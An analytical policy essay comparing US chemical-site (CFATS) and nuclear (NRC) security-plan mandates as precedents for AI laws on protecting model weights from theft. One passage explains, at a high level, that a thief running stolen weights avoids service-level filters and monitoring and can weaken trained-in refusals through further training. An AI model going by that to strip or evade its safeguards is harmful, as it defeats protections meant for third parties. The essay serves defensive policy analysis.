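# Mandated security plans at chemical and nuclear sites as precedents for laws on AI model security

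## Planning mandates, deliberate attackers and model weights

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it, instead of prescribing the measures or the result. Governments have used it mostly against accidents and contamination, such as chemical leaks, toxic waste and spoiled meat. Two US regimes have used it, or something close to it, against people who mean harm. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in force from 2007 to July 2023, required high-risk chemical sites to submit security plans for government approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, requires its licensees to have a physical security plan. Recent AI laws require large developers to write down how they protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft.

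Many of those developers already had such documents. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of these voluntary practices legally required. The chemical and nuclear regimes are much older, so they offer some record of what happens when a government orders private companies to plan against an attacker. The question here is whether that record can show that mandated plans stop attackers.

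### Where a rule takes hold

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether the government intervenes in a firm's planning, its actions, or the consequences of those actions for other people. Technology-based rules govern actions by specifying the equipment to install or the steps to follow. Performance-based rules govern consequences, for example by limiting emissions, and let the firm choose how to comply. Management-based rules govern planning. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, likewise distinguishes them as rules that explicitly impose neither the means nor the end.

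For model weights, a technology-based rule might require developers to keep every copy on machines with no internet connection. A performance-based rule might fine them for each unauthorised copy that gets out. A management-based rule would require them to identify how a copy could get out, write a plan to address those risks, and carry it out.

The plan typically has to identify the hazards, set out steps to reduce them, provide for monitoring and correction, cover staff training, and specify how the firm will judge whether the plan works. Mandates differ on whether firms must carry out their plans and whether the plans need approval in advance. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan for reductions but not to carry the plans out. The US food-safety rules known as HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) require firms to write a plan and carry it out, but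 not to get it approved first. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether a government should choose this approach depends on how hard the result is to measure and how much firms vary. If officials can easily measure the result, a performance-based rule is usually better, because it lets each firm look for the least expensive way to comply. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, officials can find one good technical solution and prescribe it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when the result is hard to measure and firms differ from one another or change over time. The firms then know things about their own operations that inspectors could not learn at reasonable cost. Even in the narrow fruit juice trade, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that no two processors worked with the same materials,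 methods and premises.

Model weights easily meet the first condition, because a government that waits to measure thefts will act too late. It is less clear that they meet the second. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation for AI because AI is so varied, and they name chemical facility security among the fields that already use it. The variety they describe is in AI's uses and resulting harms, from self-driving cars to hiring software, and in the models' internal design, training and data. Much of this matters less for theft, because every developer has to protect a store of numbers, however it built and trained its model, and a thief faces a fairly similar target at each large developer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, was able to address one list of urgent measures to all of them, such as keeping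 the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. If a plan is better than a checklist here, it is probably because developers rebuild their systems often and attackers find new methods, so a prescribed measure can go out of date before anyone amends the rule.

A planning mandate can meet the conditions and still fail, and Coglianese and Crum say that good results are "never guaranteed". The difficulty is incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer describe with a small model. In it, *C* is the cost of planning and *M* is the firm's net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on its expectation, *E(M)*. Without penalties, it will plan only if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and will carry out the plan only if *M* is greater than zero. The government can influence both decisions with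 a penalty *P*₁ for failing to plan and a penalty *P*₂ for failing to carry out the plan once it is made.

A firm that already has a plan will carry out a loss-making measure only if the loss is smaller than the expected penalty, *P*₂, which depends as much on the chance of detection as on the size of the fine. If a security measure costs a firm $2 million more than it brings in, and inspectors would catch its absence one time in ten, the fine must exceed $20 million for compliance to pay.

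Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably one in which a firm would neither plan adequately nor carry out its plan without pressure, so the government has to enforce both. The more expensive kinds of weight security plausibly fit this case. A developer has a commercial reason to guard its product, as RAND notes, but if a stolen model helps someone attack a third party, the developer does not bear most of the harm. A regulator that can check only the planning should expect firms to leave expensive measures unimplemented, while one that can check only whether firms follow their plans should expect them to follow plans that contain only cheap measures.

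The firm's expertise makes this worse. The approach is meant to draw on what the firm knows and the inspector does not, but the hazards only the firm can see are also the ones it can omit with the least risk of being caught. Coglianese and Lazer add that the conditions that make the other two kinds of rule impractical also make it hard for officials to define good management.

### What a thief takes

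A trained AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts using a massive body of data until the model performs its tasks well. RAND concentrates on the weights because they combine everything expensive about the model: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which such models process text. These models and prices are old, but they illustrate how much a thief saves by paying only to run a model and not to train it.

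A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure laid down before training starts. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know. It also thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights anyway. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

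A stock count will reveal the theft of a drum of chemicals, but no similar check will reveal the theft of model weights, because the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. To discover the theft, the developer has to notice the copying itself or come across the copy later.

Some features of weights help defenders. The files of the largest models run to terabytes, so moving them takes time and creates traffic that defenders can watch for. Developers can also keep the weights on a few secured servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with research know-how, which is scattered across documents, conversations and people's heads. But developers sell access to their models over the internet, which limits how far they can isolate the machines that hold the weights. In 2024 RAND judged that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was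 not currently feasible.

Once a copy of a model's weights leaks, the developer cannot recall it, because the holder and anyone they share it with can duplicate it on machines the developer cannot reach. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

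A stolen copy does not reliably keep the model's safeguards either. Filters on questions and answers, monitoring for misuse and the power to close an account are part of the service through which customers reach the model, so a thief who runs the model on his own hardware avoids them. Other safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, which someone who holds the weights can weaken with further training. RAND calls abuse of a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring" "eminently feasible". One successful theft can therefore undo years of careful protection.

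### Accidents and attackers

Planning mandates developed around hazards that have no intentions. Under HACCP, a meat processor examines each stage of production, identifies the points where it can control contamination, and sets and monitors a limit at each. If the firm monitors nine of those points well and neglects the tenth, it has still removed most of the danger, because bacteria do not seek out the neglected point.

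A human attacker looks for the weakest route. If the defender closes it, the attacker tries another or waits until the defender changes something. He may also learn what is in the security plan by stealing it, by reading whatever the law makes public, or with the help of an insider, a person with authorised access who steals, sabotages or assists someone outside. A good plan lists a site's weaknesses and what its owner has done about each, which is useful to attackers as well as inspectors.

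Some arithmetic makes the difference plainer. The figures are an illustration and describe no real site. Suppose a facility has ten independent routes to failure, and each has a 1% chance of producing an accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% a year.

The owner now writes a plan that closes nine of the ten routes completely. The yearly chance of an accident falls to 1%, a cut of almost nine-tenths, which a safety regulator would welcome. But if the same ten routes are ways in for a thief who can use any of them, closing nine only delays him until he surveys the site, finds the tenth and gets in.

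The 1% figure for accidents does not apply to theft. The chance of an accident is a frequency, which engineers can estimate from past failures of similar equipment. The chance of a theft depends on whether someone capable of it wants what is inside, and that can change suddenly when the contents become more valuable.

Closing nine of ten routes still helps, because attackers differ in skill and money and the tenth may be beyond most of them. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights, in nine categories, and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes and feasible only for one or both of the strongest. A developer that closed the other 30 would therefore probably shut out the three weaker classes. It could also concentrate its guards and alarms on the remaining eight, and layer its defences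 so that an intruder who defeats one still meets the next.

Even so, the breadth of that list makes a plan hard to write. It includes unpatched software, stolen passwords, forgotten copies on less secure machines, bribery, job applicants planted by a foreign service, and armed break-ins. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It concludes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. They disagreed most about espionage, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the capabilities of the strongest attackers generally, so developers have the least agreed guidance on the attackers who are hardest to stop.

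Those opponents may also be too strong for any company's plan, even one that is honest, complete and well executed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, and concluded that AI laboratories face threats from nation-states that a single company cannot handle alone. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI laboratories. They might gain if the paper's advice were followed. But RAND had already raised a similar concern, pointing to severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security.

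### Why quiet years prove little

The evidence that planning mandates work comes largely from fields where officials can count the harm. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sampled meat for *Salmonella* before and after it brought in HACCP, and found reductions of about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, warn that a before-and-after comparison does not rule out other causes. Toxic emissions in Massachusetts fell substantially under its planning law, for example, but several neighbouring states without such a law also beat the national average. Because these harms can be counted, a researcher with better data could improve on the comparison.

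Successful attacks on well-guarded sites are too rare for regulators to judge security by counting them. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar problem with chemical accidents, which are already unlikely. They observe that for accident prevention and similar problems, governments often lack clear measures of performance short of the disaster they want to prevent. Suppose one site has a 1% chance of a successful attack each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the second about 99%. An observer who sees ten years without a successful attack therefore learns almost nothing about which site he is looking at, although one is ten times safer than the other.

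Studies of accidents usually pool data from many sites and years to get enough cases. Pooling helps less with attacks, because attempts do not occur at random. A decade may pass without an attempt, and then one group may target several sites at once. The pool for AI is also tiny, because a small number of companies do most of the development.

A clean record has several possible explanations. The plan may have stopped or discouraged an attack, or no one may have attempted one. With model weights, someone may also have taken a copy without the developer finding out, so the number of known thefts is only a minimum.

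Evaluators are left with indirect evidence, and the food programme gives a reason to be careful with it. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA made in-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants, slightly under 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations of the HACCP rules at 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Those reviews alone would have suggested that the programme had failed, even though the *Salmonella* counts suggested that it had succeeded. The plants may not have been typical, and the programme might have done better still with proper plans. Food safety evaluators could at least compare the two sets of figures and investigate why they disagreed, but security evaluators usually have only the reviews. For AI, even reviews are at an early stage. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the development of protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh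 among the field's most important tasks.

There are several kinds of indirect evidence on mandated security plans. Audits and scores record whether a site has written an adequate plan and put the promised measures in place. Simulated attacks test how the defences perform against a mock adversary, within limits the organisers set. Real failures show which routes defenders left open, but seldom how many attackers gave up because other routes were closed. The chemical programme also allows a comparison of security with and without a mandate, because the legal duty to keep and follow a plan ended when CFATS expired in July 2023, while the sites and their chemicals remained.

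## How the federal chemical security rules worked

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began as Section 550 of the 2007 budget law for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress passed in October 2006. Section 550 required DHS to write security rules for high-risk chemical sites. The rules had to set performance standards and require vulnerability assessments and site security plans. DHS issued them on 9 April 2007 and they took effect on 8 June, according to Chemical Processing's *Get ready to comply with new security mandates* (2007), a trade magazine article. In December 2014 Congress replaced Section 550 with a longer statute, which appears in the United States Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2017), but left the 2007 regulations in force.

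Much of the public detail on how the programme ran comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Several of its CFATS reports share a main title.

### Which sites had to report

In November 2007 DHS published a list of 322 chemicals with a threshold quantity for each. A site that held any listed chemical at or above the threshold had to report to the department. The thresholds varied widely. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) cites butane, set at 10,000 pounds because it can catch fire if released, and oxygen difluoride, set at 15 pounds because someone could steal it for use as a weapon. The list brought in food manufacturers, universities and fertiliser warehouses as well as chemical plants. Congress exempted some sites, including public water systems, military property and anything the NRC regulates, so a nuclear plant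 did not have to satisfy both sets of rules.

A list with thresholds tells a firm plainly whether it has to report, but DHS had still not revised this one by July 2018.

A hypothetical distributor with 30 employees keeps ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, in a warehouse. The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 contained ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015). Because the distributor holds more than the threshold amount, it has to complete a Top-Screen, the online questionnaire that sites used to report their holdings. It enters its name and location, which chemicals it has, how much of each it holds and how it stores them.

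For most sites the process ended there. Just over 40,000 had filed a Top-Screen by June 2018, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). By February 2018, DHS had assessed 29,195 sites with a revised method of judging risk and rated 3,500 of them, or 12%, as high-risk. The others had no further duties unless their holdings changed. This first filter took little effort, but it relied on firms to know about the rule and report honestly. From October 2016, officials checked nearly every Top-Screen by hand before telling a site its rating.

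### Release, theft and sabotage

DHS grouped the chemicals by three ways an attacker might use them, and used a separate risk model for each. The release model estimates the risk to people living nearby if a terrorist releases the chemical at the site. In the theft or diversion model, the terrorist steals the chemical or has it diverted to him, then uses it wherever it would do the most harm. The sabotage model estimates the risk to a medium-sized US city if the terrorist takes the chemical away and mixes it with water to produce a toxic release.

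Chemical theft is the closest match to the theft of model weights. In both cases the harm happens away from the site, at a time and place the thief chooses, so its severity depends little on the site's surroundings. Theft was also the main concern under CFATS. About 90% of the roughly 3,500 sites that DHS had placed in a final risk tier by January 2013 were there because of the risk of theft or diversion.

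DHS meant its risk scores to reflect three things: the consequences of a successful attack (*C*), the threat, meaning the likelihood that someone attempts one (*T*), and vulnerability, meaning the likelihood that an attempt succeeds (*V*). The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

Risk = *C* × *T* × *V*.

GAO found in 2013 that the theft model used no threat data and that DHS treated every site as equally vulnerable. If threat and vulnerability are the same everywhere, ranking sites by risk is the same as ranking them by consequence. A site's theft tier therefore reflected how much harm the stolen chemical could do, not how hard it was to steal. Two warehouses with the same stock would get the same score even if one had armed guards and the other had a broken lock.

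Officials defended leaving out threat by saying that they could not predict where a thief would use the chemical, and that the extra detail might not justify the cost. GAO answered that DHS used threat data in its sabotage model, which also assumed an attack at an unknown place. DHS was inconsistent, but the data were mostly scores for the metropolitan area around a site, and it is not obvious that they would help much in identifying who might rob a warehouse. For model weights, location would matter even less. A regulator would want to know who might try to steal a particular developer's models, which intelligence agencies are more likely to know than the developer.

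The revised method, which DHS began applying in late 2016, scored threat, vulnerability and consequences differently. It also took better account of how much of a chemical a thief could steal, which moved some sites to a lower tier. A thief with ten sacks of a chemical can do less damage than one with a truckload, whereas a thief stealing AI model weights needs only one complete copy.

The scores put each high-risk site in one of four tiers, with tier 1 the most dangerous. In January 2013 there were 117 sites in tier 1, 406 in tier 2, 1,040 in tier 3 and 1,932 in tier 4. Suppose the distributor goes into tier 4 because of the risk of theft.

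A site could also leave the program by making itself less hazardous. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017) says that between 2007 and 2015 more than 3,000 sites that had been in a tier eliminated, reduced or changed their chemical holdings or processes and no longer counted as high-risk. Some may have had commercial reasons, but the rule gave all of them a reason to reduce the hazardous material they kept on site without an official ordering it. An AI developer can keep fewer copies of its weights in fewer places, but it must keep at least one copy unless it gives up the model.

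### From assessment to plan

Once DHS rated a site high-risk, the site had to complete a security vulnerability assessment. The assessment identified the assets an attacker might want, the threats from outsiders, insiders and outsiders with inside help, and the protection already in place. In the early years, DHS gave each site a preliminary risk tier and set the final tier after reviewing the assessment. By 2018, DHS assigned the tier first, and the site then submitted its assessment and security plan.

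Firms were best placed to describe their own weaknesses, but in 2013 DHS officials told GAO that owners tended to overstate or understate them, so the department did not use the assessment's answers about security to set tiers. The officials still thought the questions were useful because answering them prompted firms to think about vulnerability before writing a plan.

The distributor might note in its assessment that all the ammonium nitrate is in one building, that the loading dock is open during the day, and that drivers from other companies collect most of the orders.

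Next, the firm had to write a site security plan that described the site's existing and planned measures and explained how they met 18 risk-based performance standards. The standards covered areas such as the perimeter, the places where the chemicals were kept, access control, cyber security, and extra precautions when the government warned of a heightened threat. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based performance standards* (2024) provides that the acceptable layering of measures varies by tier, so tier 1 and tier 4 sites had to meet the same standards at different levels. DHS counted a planned measure only if the firm had begun to commit to it, for example by approving a budget or taking bids. The 2014 statute also required, as far as practicable, input from at least one employee with relevant knowledge and, where there was a union, from a union representative.

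CFATS was in effect a planning mandate with a minimum level of security. Its risk-based performance standards applied to a site's defences, so officials had to judge whether its measures were good enough before any attacker had tried them. Despite their name, the standards were not performance-based rules in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, which would have penalised a site when someone stole a chemical from it. CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) explained how officials interpreted the standards and evaluated compliance. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of DHS that later ran the programme.)

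Each site chose how to reach that level. The distributor could fence the whole property, but it chooses the cheaper option of keeping the sacks in a locked cage with an alarm and giving keys to only four people. DHS might well have agreed, since its officials told GAO that inspectors would probably advise a large campus-like site against paying for a perimeter fence and suggest barriers around the chemicals instead.

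### What officials could not insist on

Congress protected this freedom in the United States Code, which bars the Secretary of Homeland Security from disapproving a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure" but requires the Secretary to disapprove a plan that fails to satisfy the performance standards. DHS's regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, contains the same prohibition.

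If the officials reviewing the distributor's plan think it needs a night guard, they cannot reject the plan just because it lacks one. They have to show that the plan falls short of a standard without a guard, perhaps because no one would notice a break-in at 3 a.m. The distributor can then offer to connect its alarm to a monitoring company. If that brings the plan up to the level required for tier 4, DHS has no grounds to reject it, even if the officials still think a guard would be better.

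This bar weakened the regulator's position in negotiations. An official with a list of compulsory measures only has to point out that one is missing. Under CFATS, the official had to argue that the plan as a whole was inadequate, against a firm that knew its site better and could keep proposing cheaper substitutes. But firms could not use the bar to negotiate a lower standard, and a firm that offered nothing adequate could not get approval. Officials also gained experience as they reviewed more plans, and firms could ask inspectors to suggest several options.

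Flexible standards also had a drawback for firms. Three of the 11 trade associations that GAO interviewed for its 2018 report said inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. DHS replied that any apparent inconsistency came from the flexible standards and the differences between sites. Both could be right. An outsider who sees two similar sites with different defences cannot easily tell whether the inspectors adapted to local conditions or disagreed with each other.

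Officials could reject a plan that left an attacker an easy way in, but they could not dictate how the site fixed the problem. This makes sense when several defences can do the same job. It works less well when a measure has no good substitute, as may be true of RAND's advice to cut the number of people with access to model weights. If an AI law had a clause like the one in CFATS, a regulator could not reject a plan simply because the developer had not followed that advice. The regulator would have to show that the rest of the plan failed to make up for the omission, which would require a detailed understanding of the developer's systems.

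### Checking staff against the watchlist

Where a performance standard required sites to identify people with ties to terrorism, the 2014 statute set out how they could do it. A site could submit names to DHS's Personnel Surety Program, which compared them with the federal terrorist watchlist. It could also rely on another federal screening programme that periodically checked people against the same list, and it had to accept that programme's credential from any worker who presented one. Sites could confirm that a credential was current just by looking at it, although the statute directed them to consider stronger checks.

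The statute also protected staff and employers. DHS could not make a site in its programme submit the same person's details twice, and it had to offer redress to people who believed the information submitted about them was wrong. Sites could still set their own policies on who entered restricted areas, and unions could negotiate over how an employer used background check results.

The distributor sends in the names of the four key-holders, and none is on the terrorist watchlist. The distributor learns that the government does not already suspect them of links to terrorism, but not whether one of them is in debt and would leave the cage open for $5,000. A watchlist check can only catch people who are on the list, and most bribed engineers or planted job applicants at an AI developer would not be. The more useful precedent may be that the government checked names for private firms against a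 list they could not have compiled themselves. A similar service for AI developers would need to use different records, chiefly those about foreign espionage.

### Inspection and enforcement

DHS approved a plan in two stages. Officials first reviewed it on paper and, if it seemed to meet the requirements, issued a letter of authorisation. Inspectors then carried out an authorisation inspection at the site to check that the plan described it accurately and that the existing and planned measures were sufficient. They also helped the site resolve any gaps. If DHS was satisfied, it issued a letter of approval, and the site had to carry out the plan.

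The inspectors find the distributor's cage as described, but notice that visiting drivers wait beside it without an escort. The distributor adds an escort rule to its plan and gets approval. No one would have spotted the weakness just by reading the plan, because the distributor had not recognized it and had left it out.

After approval, sites faced recurring compliance inspections and had to audit their own compliance every year. GAO staff accompanied inspectors on two visits, in Delaware and Maryland, and both sites had received a phone call beforehand to help them prepare. At one site, the inspectors tested key cards on the building that held the chemicals, looked for breaches in the fence, and asked staff to demonstrate how deliveries arrived and how the site monitored outside contractors. At the other, they interviewed the local police and fire departments to confirm that both had received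 the site's emergency plan. These checks could establish that a lock existed and worked, but GAO's account does not mention any attempt to get past the defences as a thief would.

If a site failed to comply, DHS had to send it a written explanation within 14 days and offer a consultation. It also had to order the site to comply by a date no more than 180 days away. If the site still did not comply, or repeatedly broke the rules, DHS could impose a civil penalty, order it to stop operating, or both. When there was an imminent threat to life, DHS could order emergency measures or a shutdown without a hearing. Only DHS could sue a site to enforce the statute, so a neighbour who knew of a violation could report it but not take the site to court.

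DHS seldom used these powers. It carried out 3,553 compliance inspections between fiscal year 2014 and May 2018 and issued two orders for corrective action. Both went to tier 4 sites, which then put the missing measures in place. Officials attributed the low number of orders to their collaborative approach. DHS also issued five other orders, to four sites, with penalties totalling $38,691.88. Three of these orders were for failing to submit an approvable plan and two were for failing to submit a Top-Screen.

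In Coglianese and Lazer's model, those fines fall under *P*₁, the penalty for failing to plan. GAO does not report any fines under *P*₂, the penalty for not carrying out an approved measure, although it reported in 2015 that 34 of the first 69 sites inspected had missed a deadline for at least one such measure. A firm that weighed an expensive security measure against the likely fine would have had little reason to install it. DHS could also close a site, which was a much bigger threat if firms believed it would do so.

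### Two other ways to get a plan approved

A site could adopt an alternative security programme instead of writing its plan in the standard form. A company, an industry body or a public authority could draw up the programme, but DHS had to find that it met the same requirements. If it fell short, DHS could recommend the additional measures needed for approval. This option spared firms from rewriting descriptions of their existing arrangements in the government's format.

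In 2014 Congress added an expedited route for tiers 3 and 4, because its members and the industry had complained about the burden of writing plans and the time DHS took to approve them. The government did prescribe the measures for this route. DHS guidance published in May 2015 listed 157 of them, and a site ticked those it had in place. The site had to explain how it would install any missing measures within 12 months or what it would do instead. According to GAO's 2017 report, the sample plan required, for example, staff to rehearse their response plans at least every two years and the site to begin extra security measures within eight hours of a threat warning.

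The owner had to certify the plan under penalty of perjury. DHS could reject it only if it was deficient on its face, and a site whose plan failed that review had to use one of the other routes. There was no authorisation inspection, so inspectors would first see the site at a compliance inspection about a year after approval.

The distributor looks like the kind of firm Congress had in mind. Yet by April 2017 only 2 of 2,496 eligible sites had used the route, and one of them had since left the programme because DHS no longer rated it high-risk. Both were small, stored a single chemical and had no staff with much experience of chemical security. They liked being told what security measures to take, and a contractor estimated that one of them had saved $2,500 to $3,500 in consulting fees.

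Timing probably explains most of the low uptake of the expedited route, so the low uptake is weak evidence that firms strongly prefer writing their own plans to following a checklist. In June 2016, a year after the route opened, all but 50 of the 2,244 sites then in tiers 3 and 4 had already submitted a plan in the ordinary way. Of those 50, one had used the expedited route and 49 had yet to submit anything, so very few sites had a real choice between the two. Officials from 6 of the 11 industry organisations that GAO interviewed did think that the prescriptive measures had discouraged some sites, and one industry official pointed to the perjury clause. Some sites also told DHS that they valued the authorisation inspection because it gave them useful information about their own security.

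The content of the checklist is better evidence than the number of sites that used it. It required sites to screen and inspect every vehicle before it entered the perimeter, which an industry official considered too strict. DHS explained that a site on the standard route could propose random searches because inspectors would visit and judge whether they were adequate. On the expedited route, officials would see only the paperwork and could not tell from it whether a random-search programme was good, so they required sites to search every vehicle.

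## How a nuclear site's security plan is written, approved and changed

CFATS set the level of security a chemical site needed by how much harm its chemicals could do, whereas the NRC sets it by the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The NRC describes these attackers in its security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* (2024), known as Part 73. The licensee writes plans for defeating them, and the NRC reviews the plans and makes them part of the site's licence. Part 73 also directly prescribes many measures, so the regime is only partly management-based.

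### The attacker a site has to defeat

The NRC calls its description of the attackers the design basis threat. One version covers sabotage that would release radiation, and another covers the theft or diversion of nuclear material. The public text, in 10 CFR 73.1, describes both in general terms. The sabotage version includes a violent assault by trained people who are willing to die and who may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, cyber attack, and threats from inside the site. The NRC does not publish details such as the number of attackers.

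DHS had trouble estimating how likely an attack was at each chemical site. The NRC avoids that problem by specifying one attacker, the design basis threat, for all power reactors and requiring each licensee to show that its defences would hold. Companies then do not have to guess what intelligence agencies know, and inspectors can test every plan against a defined threat. But licensees do not have to plan for anything beyond that threat, so a plan that satisfies every requirement can still fail against a larger or better-armed group.

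Attacks by aircraft are above that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, the final rule of March 2009, treats the fires and explosions they cause as beyond the design basis. It requires licensees only to limit the damage, by preparing for an approaching aircraft and for the loss of large areas of the plant. Attacks by foreign states seem to be largely above the limit too. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the Commission's proposed overhaul of Part 73, describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors. An AI rule that copied this choice would leave out the foreign intelligence services that worry security experts most.

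Critics dispute how the NRC sets the limit. In 2006 GAO reported that NRC staff had changed some of their recommendations for revising the threat that plants must defend against after the industry objected to including certain weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO thought the process made it look as if the agency had considered what companies could feasibly defend against instead of what terrorists could do. Some allowance for feasibility is probably unavoidable, because a private guard force cannot fight an army. But the description of the threat is secret, and if it depends on both the danger and what companies can be required to spend, outsiders cannot tell which of the two led to a change.

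The defences must provide "high assurance" of protection against the design basis threat. No published probability defines the phrase. In 2016 the Commission, the appointed officials who head the NRC, decided that "high assurance" was equivalent to "reasonable assurance", the term in the safety rules, and that staff should not apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

### What the licensee designs and what the rule prescribes

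The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR 73.55*, the main security rule for power reactors, requires licensees to protect their sites through four approved plans. The physical security plan describes the barriers, alarms, guards and access controls. The training and qualification plan covers how guards learn and demonstrate their skills. The safeguards contingency plan first states the dangers, including covert diversion of material and open attack, then sets out how the site will respond. The cyber security plan covers digital systems. All four must account for local conditions that affect how well the licensee can meet the rule.

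The licensee works out what to defend by identifying target sets. A target set is a combination of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat together to cause the damage the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose a reactor needs only one of its two cooling pumps, and both draw power from one cable. The two pumps form a target set, because attackers would have to destroy both, and the cable is a target set by itself. Attackers succeed if they destroy everything in any one set, so the guards must protect at least one item in every set, in this case the cable and one pump. A second cable on a separate route might help more than another guard, because attackers would then have to reach both cables.

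Protection tightens towards the middle of the site. The outermost zone is the owner-controlled area. Within it is the protected area, and within that are the vital areas, which hold the equipment needed to prevent a serious release. The licensee has less freedom in how it guards these boundaries. The 2009 rule requires two alarm stations with equivalent functions, so that no single act within the design basis threat could disable the key functions of both. It also requires video recording, protection against waterborne vehicles, and backup power for detection equipment.

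An older version of the rule set the number of armed responders at ten but let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) go as low as five in individual cases. In 2006 the NRC proposed letting each licensee choose its own number, subject to approval, but the current rule sets a minimum of ten. A fixed minimum is crude, because a compact plant may need fewer responders than a sprawling one, but it is easier to check. Any inspector can count ten responders, but would have to judge the whole defence to decide whether seven are enough.

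Guards and fences do little against people who are allowed in, so Part 73 has a separate rule on access authorisation. Before a worker can move around unescorted, the licensee checks the person's identity, criminal record and credit history and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for worrying behaviour. The 2009 rule added repeat checks of criminal and credit records, and a new psychological assessment every five years for certain critical jobs. It also covered people who could harm the plant electronically and required reactor licensees to share information, which makes it harder for someone who loses access at one plant to start again at another. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, also lists a duty to run an insider mitigation programme that monitors whether people with access remain trustworthy.

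This goes much further than the watchlist check at chemical sites, although a well-prepared recruit with a clean record could still pass.

### Approval and later changes

A company that wants to operate a reactor submits its security plans with its licence application. *Physical Security* (2018), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for its reviewers, tells them to check whether the application explains in enough detail how the applicant will meet each requirement. They also check how detection, alarm assessment, communication and armed response combine to defeat the design basis threat. Staff review most plant equipment more or less closely depending on how much each item contributes to risk, but the security requirements do not grade measures in this way.

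NRC reviewers can reject a plan that lacks a measure prescribed by Part 73, unless the licensee has approval for an alternative, whereas officials under CFATS could not reject a plan for lacking a particular measure. Once the NRC approves the plans, they become part of the licensing basis, the commitments on which it granted the licence. An operator that ignores its plan therefore breaches the terms on which it may run the plant, which probably worries the business more than the small fines DHS imposed on chemical sites.

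Plants change too often for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve every edit to their security plans. Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), a licensee may change its plan without NRC approval if the change does not decrease the plan's effectiveness. Otherwise it has to apply for a licence amendment. In a letter to licensees, the NRC acknowledged that some had been confused about this test and explained that it concerns the plan's overall effectiveness. A licensee can therefore weaken one measure if it makes up for the loss elsewhere.

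A plant could, for example, replace an hourly foot patrol with thermal cameras and report the change afterward, provided the cameras reveal an intruder at least as quickly. If it also wanted to remove two armed responders, and its own analysis showed that the remaining team would reach the pumps too late, it would need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval first. The weakness of this test is that the licensee applies it to its own changes and saves money whenever it concludes that a cheaper arrangement is just as good. Inspectors can disagree only after the change is made. The commission's *Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans* applies much the same test to sites that store spent fuel. Those sites currently have two months to report a change, and the 2026 proposal would give them twelve.

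### How the NRC rewrote every plan after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC used orders to change security at already licensed plants, because a new rule would have taken years. An order in February 2002 required interim security measures, and one in January 2003 tightened access authorisation. In April 2003 the NRC issued two more, one on guard training and one revising the design basis threat. Every licensee had to rewrite its plans, and the NRC finished approving them on 29 October 2004, 32 months after the first order and 18 months after the last.

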